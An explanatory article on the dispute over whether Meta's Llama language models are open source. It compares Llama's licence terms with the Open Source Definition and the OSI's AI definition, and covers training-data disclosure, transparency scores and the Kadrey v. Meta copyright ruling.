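# The dispute over whether Meta's Llama models are open source

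## What did Meta release, and what does "open source" mean?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The American technology company Meta has released them since 2023 and calls them open source. By December 2024, people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives more than 650 million times, according to Meta's *The future of AI* (2024).

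The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the usual definition of open source software since 1998, rejects Meta's description of Llama as open source. So does the Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' control over their software. Critics object that Meta's licences restrict who may use the models and for what, and that Meta has not disclosed the training data. Some call Meta's use of the label open-washing, meaning that a company claims an openness its product lacks. Meta continues to use the label. When Llama appeared, nobody had settled what "open source" should mean for a language model, which is a different kind of thing from the software the term was coined to describe.

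### The parts of a model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of development. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and give the sort of answers people prefer. Both stages adjust the model's weights, which are a long list of numbers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them.

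Running a model requires code as well as weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from several kinds of code and from the training data, and notes that a developer can publish or withhold each part separately. The table below shows what Meta published of each part for Llama 3.3. It is based on the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, which researchers supported by the Dutch Research Council last updated in March 2026.

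| Part | What it does | Did Meta publish it for Llama 3.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code that fixes the model's structure: its layers and how they connect | Yes, in code and in a paper |
| Weights | Numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output | Yes for the instruction-tuned model, to anyone who accepts the licence; the base model has no download page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models |
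| Inference code | Runs the finished model | Yes |
| Training code | Adjusts the weights during training | No |
| Pre-training data | The text from which the model learns | No; Meta calls it "a new mix of publicly available online data" |
| Post-training data | Examples for tuning the model's behaviour | No; Meta gives only an assurance about its quality |

The gaps do not stop anyone from using the model. Seger and colleagues point out that the weights, architecture and inference code are enough, and a competent developer can write the inference code from scratch. With the weights, developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples so that it does a particular job better.

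Other developers publish more than Meta. BloomZ, a multilingual model, comes with the code for training, fine-tuning and running it, according to the European Open Source AI Index, whereas the only code Meta shares for Llama is the scripts that run it. The index's researchers also rank the OLMo models from the research lab AllenAI as much more open than Llama. They write that hardly anything about Llama is open except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

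### What a licence has to allow

By default, copyright law gives the owner of software the exclusive right to copy, alter and redistribute it, even when other people can download it. The owner can use a licence to grant some of those rights to others, usually on conditions. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, the Llama Community License, and has issued a new version with each generation since Llama 2. The version in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) sets terms for "use, reproduction, distribution and modification", and users must accept them before downloading.

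Programmers in the free software movement had long held that a licence should leave everyone free to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. In 1998 the OSI turned this tradition into a checklist, the Open Source Definition (OSD), which it adapted from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Bruce Perens, the main author, stressed in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that the document is not itself a licence. It specifies what a licence may contain. The current text, on the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) page, has ten criteria:

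1. Free redistribution. Anyone may sell the software or give it away as part of a larger collection, and owes no royalty for doing so.
2. Source code. The program must come with its source code, or with a well-publicised way of getting it cheaply, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes.
3. Derived works. People may modify the program and distribute the result on the original terms.
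4. Integrity of the author's source code. An author may insist that modified versions carry another name, or that changes to the source travel as separate patch files.
5. No discrimination against persons or groups. The rule reads, "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and it lists no exceptions.
6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence "must not restrict anyone from making use of the program", and the sentence ends, "in a specific field of endeavor".
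7. Distribution of the licence. Everyone who receives the program gets the same rights, with no further agreement to sign.
8. No tie to a product. The rights still hold if somebody extracts the program from the collection it came in.
9. No restriction on other software. A licence cannot dictate terms for whatever else ships on the same disc.
10. Technological neutrality. No term may depend on a particular technology or style of interface.

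The argument over Llama is mostly about criteria 5 and 6, which are deliberately broad. For criterion 6, the OSI gives business and genetic research as examples of uses that a licence may not rule out. Under criterion 5, according to the OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, a licence may note that export controls exist and bind users, but may not include those restrictions in its own terms. Nobody drafted these criteria with Meta in mind, since an early copy of *The Open Source Definition* in the Linux Gazette, an online magazine, already has both in the same words.

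The OSI argues that licences should not restrict how software is used, because nobody can know in advance what it will turn out to be good for. Its 2023 statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, gives the example of Linux, which has ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. The statement also found that the Llama 2 licence failed criteria 5 and 6.

### Who decides what counts as open source

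The OSI reviews licences against the definition and approves those that pass. One approved licence, Apache 2.0, is widely used and sets no limits on who may use the work or for what purpose. Approval matters because developers and companies have come to rely on it. The OSI's legal position is weaker than its critics and admirers sometimes assume, because no one appears to hold a registered trademark on "open source".

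The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to register "open source" as a trademark. Perens had applied for the mark, and paid the fee himself, while he was at another non-profit, Software in the Public Interest. He then moved to the OSI and assigned the mark to its co-founder Eric Raymond, and the two organisations fell out over who owned it. In June 1999 it emerged that the OSI had let the application lapse. Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark* reported Raymond's explanation that the US trademark office would almost certainly have refused the phrase as too descriptive. The OSI today lists as trademarks its name, its initials, its logo and the phrase "OSI Approved Open Source License". *Open Source Property* (2020), an essay on control of the term, likewise found "open source" in the public record only as part of longer marks.

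American law can protect some unregistered marks, so there is a small doubt about the legal status of "open source". In *Use of "open source"*, a message to an OSI mailing list, Flaschen (2007) accepted a correction from another member, Rick Moen, who said it was debatable whether the phrase alone would qualify and a court would have to decide. In any case, the OSI has relied on persuasion. In 2023 it said it had asked Meta to correct its "misstatement".

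The dispute is therefore about how the term is used, and AI researchers use it loosely. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 is not open source by the traditional software definition. They still apply the term to any model whose architecture and weights are publicly available at no cost because, they say, people increasingly use it that way. The looser sense suits their purpose because they are writing about the risk of misuse, and licence terms will not deter a malicious user. It is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether it may build a product on the model.

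### Why the software definition fits a model badly

A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Anyone who has the source can change a line and rebuild the program, often on an ordinary computer. Criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition (OSD) is based on this arrangement. It requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and excludes "intermediate forms" such as the output of a translator.

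Weights are produced by training, not written by a person, and reading them reveals very little about why the model answers as it does. On this view, they resemble a compiled program, and the real source is the training code and data. But the comparison doesn't fit fine-tuning. A developer who wants a chatbot for tax advice would fine-tune existing weights even with access to all of Meta's data, so the weights are the preferred form for that kind of change. They don't help someone who wants to know which books the model learned from, or to rebuild it without those books, because both tasks require the data.

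Retraining a Llama model from scratch is also too expensive for almost everybody. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that pre-training the 70-billion-parameter version took 1.72 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 196 years on a single chip. Later models took more. Meta used over 16,000 of the newer H100 chips at once for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent digest of published information, gives 7.38 million H100 hours for the two Llama 4 models together. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, and thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could realistically pay it. This expense weakens the case for demanding everything needed to retrain a model, but does not defeat it, because researchers can learn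 a good deal from inspecting training data without retraining anything.

In its 2023 statement on Llama 2, the OSI left open whether "open source" can apply to a language model, using the phrase "even assuming the term can be validly applied". In October 2024 it published a separate standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition. Llama also fails to meet that standard, as Heise's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* reported.

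A less demanding term, "open-weight", has also come into use for any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence says and whatever else the developer withholds. Every Llama model in general release since Llama 2 is open-weight, and neither side disputes this.

### The Llama releases and Meta's words for them

Meta's own vocabulary has shifted from one announcement to the next.

- 24 February 2023, LLaMA. Meta used a noncommercial research licence and decided on access case by case, though the weights leaked a week later. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) cites a "commitment to open science"; the phrase "open source" does not occur.
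- 18 July 2023, Llama 2. The first Llama Community License allowed commercial use, with conditions. Meta (2023) announced "the next generation of our open source large language model" and supplied "model weights and starting code".
- 18 April 2024, Llama 3, under a new version of the community licence. Meta (2024) wrote "openly available" in the title and "open source" in the text.
- 23 July 2024, Llama 3.1, under a community licence that now let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models. In Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) the largest version is "the first frontier-level open source AI model".
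- 25 September 2024, Llama 3.2, again under a community licence. This was the first release with multimodal models, meaning here that they accept images as well as text. The title of Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) has "open, customizable models", and the big model from July has become "the first open frontier-level AI model".
- 6 December 2024, Llama 3.3, under its own community licence. Two weeks later Meta wrote of "our open large language model", and further down the same post, "Because Llama is open source".
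- 5 April 2025, Llama 4, also under a community licence. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduces Scout and Maverick as "the first open-weight natively multimodal models" and then invokes "our commitment to open source". Meta previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, without releasing it.

There is little evidence that Meta retreated from "open source" to "open" to "open-weight". VentureBeat reported that on the day of the Llama 3.2 release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an audience that it was "our first open-source multimodal model". The Llama 4 post uses both "open source" and "open-weight". Meta seems to have treated the terms as interchangeable. Muse Spark Open, a later model whose weights Meta released in October 2026, also came with commercial restrictions, according to *Open source in the AI age*.

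### Permission and means

People on both sides tend to argue about two questions at once. One is whether the licence grants everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model, which a reader can check by comparing the licence with the OSD. The other is whether Meta has published enough for people to exercise those freedoms, which depends on what people need to study or change a model.

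Licensing and disclosure are separate questions. A developer might release weights under Apache 2.0 but keep all the training data secret, or publish all its documents and code under a licence that forbids commercial use. The OSI's 2023 statement dealt only with the licence. If Meta put Llama under Apache 2.0, it would resolve the OSI's objection without revealing anything more about the training data.

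## Which terms of the Llama licences conflict with the Open Source Definition?

Most of the wording in the Llama 4 licence dates from Llama 2 or Llama 3. The table below matches the terms critics object to, and a few related ones, with the relevant criteria of the Open Source Definition (OSD).

| Term | Llama versions | OSD criterion | Does it conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User cap: the largest companies need Meta's permission | All since Llama 2 | 5 (persons or groups) and 7 (same rights for every recipient) | Plainly |
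| Ban on certain lawful uses, such as running a power grid | All since Llama 2 | 6 (fields of endeavour) | Plainly |
| Duty to obey the law, as a condition of the licence | All since Llama 2 | 5 and 6 | Arguably |
| Ban on improving other language models | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 6 | Plainly |
| Naming rule for models trained with Llama | All since Llama 3, wider since Llama 3.1 | 3 (derived works) and 9 (other software) | Arguably |
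| "Built with Llama" notice | All since Llama 3 | 3 | Probably not |
| No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | 5 | Plainly |

### The user cap

A company with more than 700 million monthly active users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Until Meta agrees, the company has none of the rights in the ordinary licence, so it may not run the model even for internal research.

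Meta counts the users once for each version. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) uses the number of users in the calendar month before the release date, which was March 2025 for Llama 4. For Llama 2 the month was June 2023, according to Fortune (2023), which described the clause as a move to lock out rivals.

Suppose that Company A had 750 million monthly users in March 2025 and Company B had 10 million.

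- Company A must ask Meta before it does anything with Llama 4. If Meta refuses, the wording keeps Company A out for good, even if most of its users later leave. It may still use a finished product that contains Llama 4 and comes from another licensee, because the cap does not apply to anyone who receives the model as part of an "integrated end user product".
- Company B may start work at once. Two years later it has 800 million users, and it may go on using Llama 4 without asking, because its figure for March 2025 is still 10 million. If Meta then releases a new version with the same clause, Company B will need permission for that version.

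The clause applies to the number of users on the release date, but is easy to misread as a continuing limit. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, says that any service with 700 million or more users needs a separate licence, and does not mention the release date. The clause also counts the users of a licensee's affiliates, but nothing in the licence settles whether a later purchase matters. For example, Company B might have had few enough users on the release date, but be bought in 2027 by Company A, which had too many.

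The user count covers all of a company's products and services, whether or not they contain Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers includes both users of a company's software and customers for its hardware. A phone manufacturer with 800 million customers would therefore need Meta's permission to let ten engineers try the model.

The cap on users plainly breaches criterion 5, which bars discrimination against any group, however small. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst of open source licensing, said in The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, told the same publication that the cap alone makes the licence "non-free and not open source".

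The cap also breaks criterion 7, because not every recipient gets the same rights. Company B can modify Llama 4 and pass the result to Company A, but Company A still has to request a licence from Meta.

Very few companies have 700 million users, so the cap will not affect most developers, but it still stops the licence from complying with the Open Source Definition. In its July 2023 statement, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) did not dispute that Meta might want to restrict its competitors, but it objected to Meta calling such a licence "open source".

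### The acceptable use policy

Meta's licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy that every Llama user has to follow. Much of the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* concerns conduct that is already illegal in most places, such as fraud, human trafficking and writing malware. But Meta also forbids lawful, ordinary uses, including military and nuclear industry applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technology or heavy machinery.

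Meta itself gives the example of an electric company in the city of Burlington that wants to use Llama to help manage the local grid. Meta says the company may not use Llama for this, but may use it for other work. Meta would apply the same rule to any operator of critical infrastructure, whatever its official certification.

Criterion 6 rules out this sort of restriction because managing a power grid is a field of endeavour. In 2023, the OSI chose critical infrastructure and controlled or regulated substances as examples because work in both areas could do society a lot of good.

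The controlled substances example is less clear than the grid example. Meta lists such substances under a general ban on activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". A pharmacologist looking for a safer painkiller could argue that her research presents no such risk and is therefore allowed. But Meta introduces the list with the word "including", which suggests that it regards everything on the list as dangerous. Its answer about the Burlington grid fits that stricter reading, since Meta did not ask whether the grid software would endanger anyone.

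Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others who want to use Llama in a forbidden way to ask for permission, and considers requests case by case. This may help the pharmacologist, but it doesn't help the licence meet the definition, because the OSI describes open source as letting people decide how to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party".

The duty to obey the law is harder to classify, because the law binds users anyway. The OSI objected in 2023 that laws differ between countries and that some are unjust. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate the agreement after a breach of any term, and the user must then delete the model. A dissident who breaks a censorship law could therefore lose the right to use Llama as well as facing the state's penalty.

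The ten criteria do not mention a general duty to obey the law. However, the OSI's annotations to criterion 5 forbid licences from incorporating export controls, and Meta makes compliance with "trade compliance laws" a condition of use. On the OSI's reading, at least that condition conflicts with the definition, though someone who relied only on the text of the criteria could reasonably disagree.

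It is also unclear which version of the policy binds a user. The licence identifies the policy by its web address, and the policy refers readers to the "most recent copy" there. Neither document settles whether a developer who accepted the terms in 2025 must follow a ban that Meta adds in 2027.

### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) announced that it had reviewed the Llama 3.1 licence and concluded that it was "not a free software license". The FSF said people should not use the licence or any software released under it. The technology news site Slashdot quoted the announcement in *FSF* (2025).

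The FSF judges licences by its own standard, which begins with freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. It gave three reasons for its finding: the licence denies users their freedom, it would give Meta powers that only elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking, and it doesn't address the particular problems that machine learning creates for software freedom.

The FSF's argument about lawmaking is the most distinctive. A legislature that bans a use of AI has to debate the ban in public, courts interpret it, and voters can remove the people responsible. Meta writes its policy alone and can end the licence of anyone who breaks it. But the policy applies only to people who choose to use Meta's model, and anyone who dislikes the terms can choose another. The argument therefore explains why free software licences leave such matters to the law better than it shows that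 Meta is governing anyone.

The objection would apply whichever uses Meta had chosen to forbid. In April 2026 the FSF's licensing manager took the same view of Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid a list of harmful applications, for example in surveillance and crime prediction. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the FSF called these licences nonfree and unethical.

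The FSF argued that the restrictions stop people from using a program for the common good, and that developers can still use such licences to exercise power over users. It also complained that the licences do not require developers to supply what users need to control their own computing, including the complete training inputs and the source code for training. Meta defends its restrictions as safeguards against misuse, but the FSF holds that a good motive does not affect whether a licence is free.

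### Training and naming other models

Developers often use a large model to improve another one, for example by training a smaller model on thousands of sample answers generated by the large one. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta forbade developers from using the model or its output to improve "any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself or models derived from it. The Llama 3 licence had the same rule, with an exception for Llama 3 and its derivatives.

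Meta later wrote in its FAQ that the old licences restricted the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the clause covered only large language models. Both versions restrict building language models, which is a field of endeavour that matters to many of the people who would want Llama. The restriction therefore plainly conflicts with criterion 6 as it applies to the model itself. A ban that covered only the model's output would have been more debatable, because the OSD was not written with the output of programs in mind.

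Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1. A lawyer's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows the whole clause struck out. Meta instead extended a naming rule. The Llama 3 licence required developers who built a model from Llama 3 to start its name with "Llama 3". Since Llama 3.1, the name must start with "Llama" even if the developer used only Llama's output.

In Meta's example of the rule, a developer generates a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1 405B, trains its own model on it and releases the result. The developer must give the new model a name like "Llama Xxxx", even if it contains none of Llama's weights. The rule applies only to models that the developer distributes, so a company can give any name to a model it keeps in-house.

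It is arguable whether this naming rule breaks the OSD. Criterion 4 lets an author require modified versions to carry a different name, which protects the author's reputation if someone else's changes go wrong. Meta requires the same name, which the criteria don't explicitly allow or forbid. The best argument against the rule relies on criterion 3, which covers derived works, and criterion 9, which covers other software. But criterion 9 concerns software distributed alongside the licensed program, and a model trained on Llama's output is usually distributed separately.

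If a second company adopted Meta's naming rule for its own models, nobody could release a model trained on output from both companies' models, because its name can't begin with two different words. Developers who use the Llama name must also follow Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill they earn under it belongs to Meta.

The requirement to display "Built with Llama" is much easier to reconcile with the definition. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display the words, which can go on a website, in the interface, in a blog post, on an "about" page or in the documentation. Meta wants them to be prominent, and would not accept a mention on the last page of a four-page article. But open source licences commonly require credit, and the OSI has approved one, the Common Public Attribution License, that can require it on screen. If this notice were Meta's only unusual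 term, the licence would have a fair chance of approval.

Under a clause that has attracted less attention, anyone who sues Meta or another party, claiming that Llama or its output infringes their rights, loses their licence on the day they file. Apache 2.0 has a similar provision, but it covers only patent claims and ends only the patent licence. Under the Llama 4 terms, a novelist who sued over the use of her books would lose the right to use the model at all. The OSI accepts the narrower kind of clause, so it is hard to be sure that the wider kind conflicts with the Open Source Definition.

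### The OSI's second statement

The OSI assessed Llama again in February 2025 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It found that the Llama 3 licences still broke criteria 5 and 6. It agreed with the FSF about the Llama 3.1 licence and added that that licence failed at freedom 0. It also complained that Meta had kept all the old restrictions and introduced new ones.

By then the OSI had published its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which some people in the open source community disliked. The OSI accused "a couple of individuals" of mixing up their criticism of the OSAID with the argument about Llama. It wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the OSAID because the licences already failed the older Open Source Definition. It had also accused Meta of misusing the term "open source" more than a year before the OSAID existed.

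The OSI is right that the user cap breaks criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition. That conclusion doesn't depend on accepting any part of the OSAID or on requiring developers to disclose any training data.

### The exclusion of Europeans

The newest restriction that the OSI objected to in 2025 concerned the European Union and followed a dispute about data protection. In the spring of 2024, Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI models on their public posts. Privacy campaigners complained that this would break the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and in June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the data sources for Llama 4, along with people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant.

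In July 2024 Meta said that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, but not in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. It still planned to offer text-only models there. On 19 September Meta and several dozen other companies and researchers published an open letter blaming inconsistent regulatory decisions for holding back AI in Europe. They asked for quicker, clearer rulings on using European data for training.

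Meta released Llama 3.2 six days later, with the exclusion in its acceptable use policy. It used the clause again for Llama 3.3, although that model handles only text, and for Llama 4. The Llama 4 version withholds all rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt.

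Meta's September clause conflicted with the OSD, but its July announcement did not, because the OSD does not require a developer to launch a product everywhere. For example, Meta does not offer its Llama 4 API in the EU, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The API lets other people's programs send requests to a model on Meta's own servers, and Meta can decide where to sell that service without affecting anyone's rights in the weights.

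Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 discriminate against a group of persons, which breaks criterion 5 as plainly as the user cap does. A developer in Berlin has no right to use the multimodal models, even if a friend in Boston gives her the files. If Meta had instead released Llama 3.2 under Apache 2.0 and only blocked downloads from Europe, she would have had the same rights as her friend once she got the files.

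The developer in Berlin may use Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and the two small text models in Llama 3.2. She may not use the two larger Llama 3.2 models, which accept images. She may use neither Llama 4 model, Scout or Maverick, because both are multimodal. The exclusion depends on what a model can do, so it applies even if she uses the model only for text. The table compares her position with some others, mostly from the FAQ.

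| Who | What they may do with the multimodal models |
|---|---|
| A self-employed developer in Berlin | Nothing, except as the end user of someone else's product |
| A company based in Germany | The same, even if it has an American affiliate that may use them |
| A German resident employed by an American company | Use them at work, but not for personal projects |
| An American company with an office in Munich | Build with them, using its Munich staff, and sell the product in the EU |
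| A German customer of that company | Use the product |

The German customer therefore loses little, but the German company may not build a product that an American competitor can develop in Munich and sell to the same customers.

A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum compared the exclusion with the main licence, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which grants "worldwide" rights. The two are consistent if "worldwide" describes where a licensee may use the model and the exclusion determines who can be a licensee. The American company in Munich fits that reading, as does a developer in Norway or Switzerland, who keeps her rights because those countries are outside the EU.

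The OSI wrote that Meta had excluded "any persons in the European Union" "without explanation". The first claim is too broad, because the exclusion doesn't apply to the text models or to end users. The second is fair about the licence, which gives no reason. The Dutch technology site IO+ suggested in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* that the EU's AI Act was the motive, but this appears to be a guess. Meta's complaints in 2024 were mainly about data protection, but that explanation became weaker in May 2025, when Meta began training on European users' public posts and left the exclusion in place.

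In August 2026 Meta's FAQ still listed the exclusion for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. That month Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model outside the Llama family, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). That licence gives German and American companies the same rights.

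## Must an open-source model disclose its training data?

The other main issue in the dispute over Llama is disclosure, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) covers in its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Version 1.0 requires developers to disclose a great deal about their training data, but not always to release the data itself.

### What the OSAID requires

The Open Source Initiative applies the free software movement's four freedoms, to use, study, modify and share, to AI systems. The developer must also supply what people need to exercise those freedoms:

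- Code. This means all the source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence.
- Parameters. These are the weights and other settings, under terms the OSI approves. The OSI avoids the word "licence" here because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights.
- Data information. The developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

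The data information must cover all the training data, including any the developer can't share, and explain where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that other people can get, whether free or for a fee, and say where to get it.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets a developer do with it.

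| Class of data | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Text that anyone may copy and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can read while they stay online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | An archive that a publisher sells | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patient records | Describe it in detail |

The last class is the reason the OSI doesn't always require the data. A hospital might train a model on patient records that privacy law forbids it to publish. If open source required the data, the model could never qualify, even if the hospital published everything else. With a good description of the data, a second hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Copyright creates a similar problem, because some countries let developers train on a work without letting them redistribute it.

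The OSI also argues that training data is not source code, since developers don't necessarily use the data when they modify a trained model. That is true of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning doesn't require the original training code either, and the OSI requires that code to be available. The OSI also wants people to be able to retrain a system, for example after removing the non-public data, and which data is missing matters a good deal for retraining.

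### How the OSI drafted and tested the definition

The OSI started work in 2022 and later hired the firm Do Big Good to run a public drafting process with more than 50 volunteers. In early 2024, four groups each examined one system: Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a software library for computer vision. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta.

The volunteers voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share a system. Training code and parameters came out as "required", but training datasets only as "maybe required". The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that it drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" arbitrarily. It wanted to test whether a definition that didn't require datasets would still admit Pythia, whose training data faces a legal challenge in the United States, and exclude Llama, Grok and Phi.

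So the OSI had a good idea of the right answers before it ran the test. Checking a definition against cases that seem clear is normal, but it makes the results weak evidence against Llama on their own, because the OSI would probably have revised a draft that Llama satisfied.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
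| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

In its report on the process, the OSI attributes all four failures to missing components. In its answers to questions, it adds that incompatible legal terms may also be to blame, but it doesn't give separate reasons for each model. Meta published neither Llama 2's training code nor a list of its training data, and the licence restricts use. Any one of these would be enough to explain Llama 2's failure.

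Volunteers signed up to review 13 AI systems, but most couldn't finish because they couldn't find the documents they needed. One reviewer complained in the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Initial Report on Definition Validation* that no single place listed each component and its licence. The OSI says the results are not certifications. It does not plan to review individual AI systems in future, and has left others to apply the definition to later Llama models.

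### What Meta has disclosed about Llama's data

Meta gave its fullest account of training data with the first LLaMA, in February 2023. In *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models*, its researchers listed seven sources and the share of the training mix that came from each:

- 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- 15% from C4, a cleaned-up version of the same archive
- 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books
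- 2.5% from scientific papers
- 2% from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites

"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" explained how Meta had filtered each source of the model's training data. Within two months, the start-up Together and several research groups had used the description to build RedPajama, a public imitation of the dataset with about 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes).

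Meta has not published a comparable list since.

| Release | Tokens in pre-training | What Meta disclosed about the sources |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Up to 1.4 trillion | Seven named sources, with percentages |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | Publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | About 15 trillion | Publicly available sources; for Llama 3.1, also a rough split by type of content |
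| Llama 4 | About 40 trillion (Scout) and 22 trillion (Maverick) | Public and licensed data, plus data from Meta's products |

Meta's disclosures declined overall, but it revealed more about Llama 3's training data than about Llama 2's. In the Llama 3 paper, Meta described its filtering at some length and said that about half the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Still, nobody could assemble the dataset for Llama 2, 3 or 4 from what Meta has published.

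Meta therefore disclosed the most about its training data for the release with the most restrictive licence, the first LLaMA. Researchers could find out roughly what that model was trained on, though they could not use it commercially. A start-up can build a business on Llama 4 but has little idea what data Meta used to train it.

### Meta's transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power (34 indicators); the model and its release (30); and what happens once people are using it (36).

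Meta scored 31, down from 60 in 2024, while the average fell from 58 to about 41. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

The two years' scores aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Some of the new indicators are strict. For example, Meta published the number of chip-hours it used to train Llama 4 but got no credit, because the researchers wanted the number of arithmetic operations. Still, Meta's score fell much further than the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4.

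Llama 4 earned points on five of the 20 training data indicators in Stanford CRFM's report on Meta. Meta got credit for disclosing its general methods of acquiring data, its web crawler, its use of data from its own products, the notice it gives users of those products, and the total size of the dataset. It got none for the names of public datasets or licensed sources, the filtering methods, or the mix of languages.

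One indicator Llama 4 failed is taken directly from the OSAID. It requires a company to list all publicly available training data and all training data obtainable from third parties, and to say where to get both. Meta provided neither list, so Llama 4 does not meet the OSAID's requirement for data information.

Other developers of popular open-weight models scored about as low as Meta, with DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. IBM, which also releases its weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM's score is good evidence that a commercial developer can disclose more than Meta does.

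### Meta's reasons for caution

Meta rejected the OSAID immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). A spokesperson said the company was taking a "cautious approach" to disclosing details such as training data while regulations like California's transparency law were still changing. This is a reason to wait for the final rules but a poor one for continued secrecy, since the California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

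Copyright probably helps explain why Meta stopped listing its training sources. The first LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books, which Meta's researchers named in their paper. In July 2023 a group of writers including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that passage. Meta released Llama 2 the same month without a list of sources. There is no proof that the lawsuit caused the change, but it showed that a detailed list could be used against Meta in court.

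Much more about Llama's training data came out in court. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it expected. It downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer copyrighted works without permission, and used them to train several versions of Llama. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, quotes a Meta employee's view that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

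On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He found the use "highly transformative", because people read books for entertainment and education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can perform many tasks. He then considered three ways in which the copying might have harmed the authors:

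- Llama might reproduce their books. Chhabria found that it could not output a meaningful amount of them.
- The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. He held that the law does not entitle them to control that market.
- Llama might help people flood the market with competing books. He thought this argument could be very important in such cases, but the authors had not supported it well enough.

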